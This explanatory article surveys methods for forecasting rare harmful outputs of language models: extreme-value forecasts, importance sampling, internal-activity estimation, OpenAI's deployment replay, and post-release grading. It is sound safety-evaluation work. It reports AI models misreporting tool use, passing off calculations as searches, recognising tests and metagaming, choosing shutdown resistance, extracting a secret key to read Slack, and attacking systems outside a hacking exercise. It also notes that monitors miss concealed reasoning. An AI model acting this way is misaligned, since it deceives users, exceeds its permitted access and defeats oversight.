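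The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled at least 100 outputs per query and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three when assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test. In some cases, a query in the larger set produced the information more than half the time, although no test query had. The method predicted this 75% of the time.

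The researchers also applied the method to ordinary instructions with no harmful purpose. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, such as ones telling a model to act as a sales or medical assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the normal distribution. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions. A model's choice between two answers is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools.

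Forecasts can also help testers decide where to search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who could generate more attack queries with a cheaper model or fewer with a more expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that succeeded more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

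None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. The formula also implies that the worst query's elicitation probability approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. That may be true of a model that contains the dangerous information but has been trained not to reveal it, but it would be wrong for a model that lacks the information or a system in which other software blocks the output.

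### Repeated sampling and its false alarms

To use the score, a developer needs elicitation probabilities above zero for the riskiest test queries, and measuring these takes many samples when harmful outputs are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues showed how much a single output can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took one output per request, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and then sampled 10,000 outputs at a temperature of 1.

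| Model | Requests with a harmful single output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on a single output, but they differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than either on a single output, but much safer after repeated sampling.

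Some of the increase could come from errors by the grader, a fine-tuned language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, it would flag at least one output for 63% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful one. The Olmo results suggest a lower error rate, about 2 in 100,000 even if every flagged Olmo output were a false alarm. At that rate, false alarms would account for only 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. Most of Llama's increase is therefore probably real, unless the grader wrongly flags Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo's.

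### Importance sampling

Drawing ten thousand samples for every query takes a lot of compute, and even that is too few for the rarest outputs. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing outputs from a second model, called the proposal model, that produces the harmful behaviour more often. The evaluator then corrects for the difference between the two models' output probabilities. Jessica Taylor's method for learning from simulated catastrophes makes the same kind of correction for inputs.

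Let f(y) be the probability that the tested model gives output y to a query, g(y) the probability that the proposal model does, and h(y) equal 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is

p = Σ f(y) h(y) = Σ g(y) × [f(y) / g(y)] × h(y)

The second sum is an average over outputs from the proposal model, so an evaluator can estimate it from k samples:

estimate of p = (1/k) Σ [f(yᵢ) / g(yᵢ)] h(yᵢ)

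An output's weight is the ratio f/g, which is small when the proposal model produces that output much more often than the tested model would.

Suppose the true elicitation probability is one in 10,000. An evaluator who takes 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful output. If the proposal model produces harmful outputs 20% of the time, 500 samples from it will include about 100. Their average weight is 0.0001 / 0.2, or one in 2,000, so the estimate comes to

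(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001

If every harmful output had the same weight, the typical error of this estimate would be about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million outputs, 2,500 times as many, to match that accuracy. In practice, the weights vary widely and a few heavily weighted outputs can largely determine the estimate, so the reduction is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. Their comparison may understate the reduction for the rarest behaviours, because it used only 10,000 ordinary samples per query.

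The proposal model must be less safe than the tested model but still resemble it. Angell and colleagues made one by altering the tested model's internal activity as it ran, then blended it with the original. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration and the blend that gave the most stable estimates. A stronger alteration produces more harmful outputs, but the outputs are less like the tested model's, so the weights vary more.

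An evaluator may get no warning when the proposal model is a poor match. Suppose half of the tested model's harmful outputs are of a kind that the proposal model almost never produces. Most sets of 500 samples will contain none of that kind, so the estimate will usually be about half the true value. The method is still technically unbiased, because in the rare sets that include such an output, it gets a very large weight.

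Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in response to innocent but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer behavior.

Because the estimates take little compute, they could also measure how much a request's wording affects its risk. They had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more persuasive. For one request, the riskiest rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated elicitation probability from about one in 7 million to one in 700. When they took 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests, the model gave at least one harmful output to 11% of the original versions and to 61% of the riskiest rewordings. A developer who measures the elicitation probability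 of only one wording therefore learns little about the risk of the request itself.

They then used some of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of tested queries exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will.

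These predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers split the rewordings at random, so different versions of the same request usually appeared in both sets. The second set was also only a little more than twice as large as the first. Because the formula uses the observed shares directly, it gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest elicitation probability in the test. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, which can extrapolate beyond that point.

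### Estimating risk from a network's internals

Importance sampling fails if even the proposal model never produces the harmful output. The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of making AI systems safe, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without ever finding an input that causes one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random, to illustrate why this might be possible. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit string, but we can easily estimate that one in 2²⁵⁶ inputs would give it by treating the bits as fair coin flips.

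The same reasoning could apply to patterns of activity inside a neural network. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

No test could measure such a probability directly. The estimate holds only if the features are independent. If one conversation topic activates all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1%.

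The center is particularly concerned about a model that behaves well in tests because it recognises them, but badly in real use. Such a model would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, though perhaps too rarely for testers to notice. Even a rough estimate would expose the model if it showed that the chance of a catastrophe was far higher than for a model that caused harm only by accident.

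Wu and Hilton tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They fed the models random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often the models would give a particular next token the highest score. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

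Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. A third split the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turned 65,536 real observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Suppose, for example, that the model outputs the token only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual on one input in 10,000. The observations will include six or seven unusual examples of each part but almost certainly no input where both are unusual. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations will have two unusual parts, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million.

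Both importance sampling methods did better than this one, and all three did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in internal methods because importance sampling requires finding actual examples of the rare output, as testers do when they attack a model. Developers already train models on examples from these attacks. If they could estimate a risk from a model's internals, they could instead train the model to lower the estimate, even for failures nobody had found.

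### Later results

The way Wu and Hilton scored the methods affected this ranking. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, their measure of error is

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance sampling methods often gave because their search found nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

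Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero, and added their own internal method, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in 100 million could consist of eight stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with many points that represent possible internal activity, discards those furthest from producing the target token, then copies and slightly varies the rest. It repeats this until the remaining points produce the token, then multiplies together the shares that survived each stage to estimate the event's probability.

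When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's internal method on the two-layer model. Importance sampling's lead in the earlier study therefore seems to have depended partly on the adjustment. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's internal method beat theirs because it usually overestimated. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer a method that usually overestimates, but a developer with a limited budget for investigating alarms might not.

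The new method also makes assumptions about independence, in the mathematical description of typical activity that it draws its points from. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to a poor match between this description and the real activity.

The Alignment Research Center has turned to simpler networks, where it can prove how accurate its estimates are. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied untrained networks with random weights. Their method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network.

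They compared it with drawing 5,695 ordinary samples, which takes about the same amount of computation. Sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, because it nearly always gives an estimate of zero. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about two in a million. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

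This is an advance on sampling, but the networks are very unlike a chatbot. Training gives a model's weights structure that a method designed for random weights cannot account for. According to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of small trained networks, just matching ordinary sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, would be "a major research breakthrough". Even small language models such as Llama-3.1-8B have billions of parameters.

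A method that describes each layer separately can give wrong estimates because it loses track of how the layers are related. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks that the answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips will estimate that they agree half the time. The center acknowledges this flaw, and that probably no computer could produce accurate estimates for arbitrary networks. It hopes to do better for real models by using information about how training produced their weights.

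### New queries, persistent users and long conversations

The methods estimate different things and need different kinds of access to a model:

| Method | What it estimates | What it requires | Hardest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | risk from the worst of many new queries | elicitation probabilities for a sample of similar queries | up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test |
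| Importance sampling of outputs | elicitation probability of one query | the model's weights and a less safe version of it | single replies from small open models |
| Estimation from internals | how often a defined set of inputs produces an output | the model's weights and samples or a precise description of the inputs | one-token outputs from models with up to four layers |

All of them can miss new kinds of query. In the invented example, the worst of 100,000 queries had a forecast elicitation probability of 1.7%. But suppose one real query in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the test and has an elicitation probability of 20%. About ten of the 100,000 queries would be of this kind, and the chance that at least one of them produces a harmful output would be 89%. Developers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by taking test queries from past conversations.

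The Alignment Research Center suggests defining a very broad distribution of inputs that gives even strange queries a small probability. This might reveal that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, but it would not show how often one would happen in use, because the probabilities would not match how often people send each query.

Jones and colleagues tested only users who do not adapt to the model's replies. A real user who gets a refusal can send the same request again or reword it. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, somebody who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful output. Users can also tell each other what works. If the worst query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 1.7% and one person sends it once, it probably won't produce a harmful output. If 1,000 people copy it from a website and each send it once, the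 developer should expect about 17 harmful outputs. A forecast of the worst-query risk is useful even when the query is rare, but it doesn't show how many people will send it.

Grader error can distort an estimate more with importance sampling than with ordinary sampling. In the example of the proposal model that fails 20% of the time, each harmful output had an average weight of one in 2,000. Harmless outputs are more common in the tested model than in the proposal model, so their average weight is 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless output among 500 sampled outputs, the error will typically add 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true elicitation probability. An evaluator should therefore have a person read the most heavily weighted outputs that the grader has flagged.

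Harm that develops over many steps is even harder to forecast. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to a conversation with a simulated user by multiplying the weights of the model's replies. But these products vary far more than the weights of single replies. If each of 20 replies has a weight of either one half or two, the weight of the whole conversation can range from about one millionth to about one million, so a handful of conversations could determine the estimate.

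An evaluator also has to recognise the harm. If a grader read each of the 20 agreeable replies about the supposed mathematical discovery separately, the evaluator would estimate an elicitation probability close to zero for every query in that conversation. To estimate the risk, the evaluator would have to grade whole conversations with a realistic simulated user.

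## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

A forecast from a small test is only as good as the test's queries. The most realistic queries a developer has are the ones people sent to its previous model, and OpenAI uses these in a method called deployment simulation. The company takes conversations with a released model, removes a reply from each and has an unreleased model write a new one. It then uses the share of new replies with a particular fault to forecast how common that fault will be after release.

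### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, Y. It keeps each message and everything before it, and discards the rest.
2. The new model, X, writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has been tracking.
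4. The developer adds any such faults to its list, freezes the grader's instructions for every fault, and measures how often each one occurs.
5. If the developer releases X, it runs the same grader on real conversations with X and compares the results with the forecast.

The method estimates r(X), the share of replies with a given fault when people actually use model X, as r(X → Y), the share when X continues conversations from Y. If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 replayed replies for hate, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

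Freezing the grader matters because a developer who could adjust it after release could make almost any forecast look right. But a frozen grader makes the same kinds of mistake before and after release, so the forecast could match the later figure perfectly even if half the flags were false alarms both times. The final comparison therefore checks how well a developer can predict what its grader will flag, and the grader's accuracy needs a separate check.

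### The GPT-5 study

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They applied the same exclusions to the real traffic they checked the forecasts against, so the study can't show how well the forecasts hold for the people and tasks it left out.

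The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing tests, which covered nine of the 20 behaviours and were built from prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that each behaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model.

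The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main analysis uses these April forecasts. OpenAI's June announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the revision. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not beat either simpler forecast by a statistically significant margin.

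### Predicting the direction of change

In 13 of the 27 cases that the existing tests covered, the rate of some harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and the existing tests did so in seven (54%). When Williams and colleagues included all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right about 84% of changes this large. Smaller changes were harder to predict. Across all 27 cases that the existing tests covered, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

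Ties account for part of the gap between 92% and 54%. The existing tests found no extremist content from any of the four models, so they could not predict whether its rate would rise or fall at any of the three releases, and the researchers counted this as three errors. Without those cases, the simulation predicted nine out of ten directions correctly and the existing tests predicted seven. Extremist content was also very rare in real traffic. GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 corresponds to about four replies in a sample of 200,000, so the measured change to the next model could easily be chance. The simulation probably predicts direction better than the existing tests, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

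The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation had predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but did not mention that this figure applied only to large changes in some of the behaviours.

### Predicting the rate

A sample of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows how much their quality varied. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

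| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. According to OpenAI, the median forecast across all releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

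The largest error is in the last row, where the simulation underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model passes off arithmetic done in its browser as a web search. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the fault to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the real count of K faults in N replies:

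score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means that the real count was less surprising given the forecast. Averaged over the 20 behaviours, the simulation scored slightly worse than the no-change forecast (p = 0.66). If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

Common faults dominate this average. The poor forecast for invented facts moved it about 70 times as much as the forecast for extremism, although extremist content may well do more harm. The researchers also first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Correcting this single number turned the simulation's small overall advantage into a small disadvantage. OpenAI's announcement omits the overall result and reports only the comparison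 for large changes.

The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, though, and the no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that factor whenever one does. The better argument for the simulation is that it can give a warning, as it did for lying about tools, while a no-change forecast never can.

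The simulation gave a closer estimate than the existing tests for six of nine kinds of harmful content in GPT-5.4 (p = 0.047). The researchers advise against treating this as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the comparison forecasts after seeing the results.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own users. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

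r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference must come from the test environment or from chance. In the second, only the conversations differ.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a fault occurs in 40 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. When the model replays its own users' conversations, the rate is 10 per 100,000, and when it replays conversations from GPT-5.2's users, the rate is 20. The replay environment cuts the measured rate to a quarter and the older conversations double it, so the forecast is half the real rate.

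The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the model ran on different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If they are right, that is good news, because a developer can fix its own software much more easily than it can predict what people will ask. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it still warned that its replay estimates probably contained "meaningful bias".

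The age of the conversations also matters. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. Williams and colleagues had sampled past conversations from a long period to average out seasonal variation, but now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

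### Searching for unknown faults

A grader with a fixed list of faults can only count those faults, so the automated audit has to find any others. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new fault that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Their audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and they conclude that the audit "would have surfaced" it before release. OpenAI also makes a stronger claim in the announcement, that the method "helped surface novel forms of misalignment before release". The paper's evidence doesn't support this, since it consists of a single fault found in retrospect.

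After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited 700,000 real conversations for kinds of fault missing from their list and found none. They had calculated in advance that a fault occurring once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, they can be 95% confident of catching every new kind that occurs at least once in 35,000 replies.

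The weak point is the assumption that the audit misses nothing. In a related test, OpenAI took serious cases of misbehaviour by coding agents, removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from its monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at least 2 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, the level at which people usually review them. A monitor may therefore give an unfamiliar fault a raised score that is still too low for human review.

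### When a model recognises a test

Replay may also help address evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that this awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked which of the two it came from. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests, depending on the kind. Traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a prompt read like an exam question or asked for a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or getting help with schoolwork.

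A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for such thoughts. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It engaged in metagaming, or reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it, in 62% to 76% of the test samples and 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

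This is strong evidence that tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but the experiment was easier than an actual forecast. GPT-5.2 continued conversations that contained its own earlier replies. An unreleased model has to continue from another model's replies, and it might detect that they don't sound like its own.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

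Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, whose contents have usually changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools. This model reads each command and writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The session record helps the simulator reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

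The researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had worked with a coding agent. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still be able to tell them apart.

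OpenAI used the method before releasing its next models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 54,218 past coding tasks continued by both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

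The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Sol was a fairly weak standard, since OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did. In April's replay, GPT-5.5's rate of equally severe behaviour was only 0.01%, although OpenAI has since changed the tasks and added categories of misbehaviour, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This probably matters less for the most destructive actions, which a monitor can often recognise without reading the reasoning.

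Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. In the remaining tasks, the models could still have been aware of the evaluation without saying so. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary on the whole system card, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

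### Audits with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its compilers offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right in 64% of comparisons about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault, compared with 50% for guessing.

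WildChat can reveal faults that did not exist when people wrote the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use. But for six behaviours closely tied to agents' work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

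Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which the grader can judge only by comparing the model's output with its apparent beliefs.

Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the check does little to rule out that bias.

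This comparison applies the method to other companies' models, but it doesn't test whether the results match those companies' private traffic. The published evidence on this comes from OpenAI's staff and concerns OpenAI's models. Anthropic's test in which newer Claude models took over mental health conversations is also a kind of replay, but it can't forecast how common a behaviour will be because the conversations were chosen to be difficult.

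### Users, rare failures and new abilities

Replay is clearly better than invented prompts when events are already under way, because it includes people in trouble roughly as often as they appear in the sampled traffic. But the grader judges only the new reply. If the child's question about heating food were in the sample, the grader would see the advice to use a microwave and nothing about the metal bowl. In real use, the child's next message might mention sparks. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses such reactions to find unknown faults, but in replay no user reacts to the new reply.

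For the same reason, replaying can't follow a loop in which a user and a chatbot gradually change each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement. This is reassuring for their 20 behaviours, which a grader can usually recognise in a single reply, but it is little evidence about beliefs that build up over many agreeable replies, none of which the grader would flag.

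Their error analysis gives some indirect evidence about loops. Replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's changed the rate of each behaviour by at most a factor of about 2.5, which includes any effect GPT-5.4 had already had on what its users wrote. But GPT-5.4's conversations came from two weeks in the month it was released, so a dependence that takes months to develop would hardly show up in them.

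Replaying past conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A replay of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, and a developer would need to replay about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at failures that occur in about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling, but they have not tested this.

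That remedy also fails if nothing in the old conversations would trigger the bad behaviour. People mostly ask a model for things it can do, so conversations with an old model may never call for the new one's added abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to OpenAI, AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500.

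Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would also attack real targets. A replay of ordinary coding tasks would have been harder to recognise as a test, but few of those tasks would have given Astra a reason to attack anyone.

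## Measuring harm after release

Replaying past conversations can't show how people react to a new model's replies, what they do with its new abilities or what happens to them afterwards. A developer can learn these things only after release, and even then only in part. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that the correct label for a deployed system's output may arrive late or never. A chatbot's advice about a drug dose reaches the developer's logs at once, but the hospital that later treats the patient has no reason to tell the developer. Similarly, OpenAI had the ChatGPT conversations that fed Allan Brooks's delusion, but it didn't have the conversation with Google's Gemini that, according to Fortune (2025), helped him escape it.

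### When most flags are false

Nobody can read every conversation, so developers rely on automated graders to find the harmful ones. Bauschard's *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. When the messages it is looking for are this rare, even a good grader produces mostly false alarms.

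Let p be the true prevalence, s the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = s p + f (1 − p)

Suppose p is one in 10,000, s is 90% and f is 0.1%. In a million outputs, the grader would give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |

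The grader flags 1,090 outputs when only 100 are harmful, so the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false. If the grader flagged 0.12% of the next model's harmless replies instead of 0.1%, the measured rate would rise by 18% with no change in harm.

A developer who knew s and f could solve the equation for p:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

This method is too sensitive to errors in f to use here. If f were 0.1% but the developer believed it was 0.09%, the estimate of p would be double the true value, and if the developer believed it was 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. To measure f to within about 1% of its value, people would have to check some ten million harmless outputs by hand.

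Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. A reviewer who reads 200 of the 1,090 will typically confirm 16 or 17 of them, which implies about 90 real cases, give or take 20. To include the cases that the grader missed, the developer also needs a random sample of the unflagged outputs:

prevalence = (share flagged × share of flags confirmed) + (share not flagged × share of those found harmful)

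Harmful outputs that the grader misses are harder to count. If a reviewer reads 3,000 unflagged outputs and finds nothing wrong, the zero-failure bound still allows up to one harmful output in 1,000, or about 1,000 missed cases in the million. The developer can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from outputs that scored just below the grader's threshold, then reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. It can also run the grader on outputs already known to be harmful. If the grader catches 90% of them, the 90 confirmed cases imply about 100 in total. But if the developer found the known cases with the same grader, the catch rate will be too high and the correction too small.

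### Testing while the data arrive

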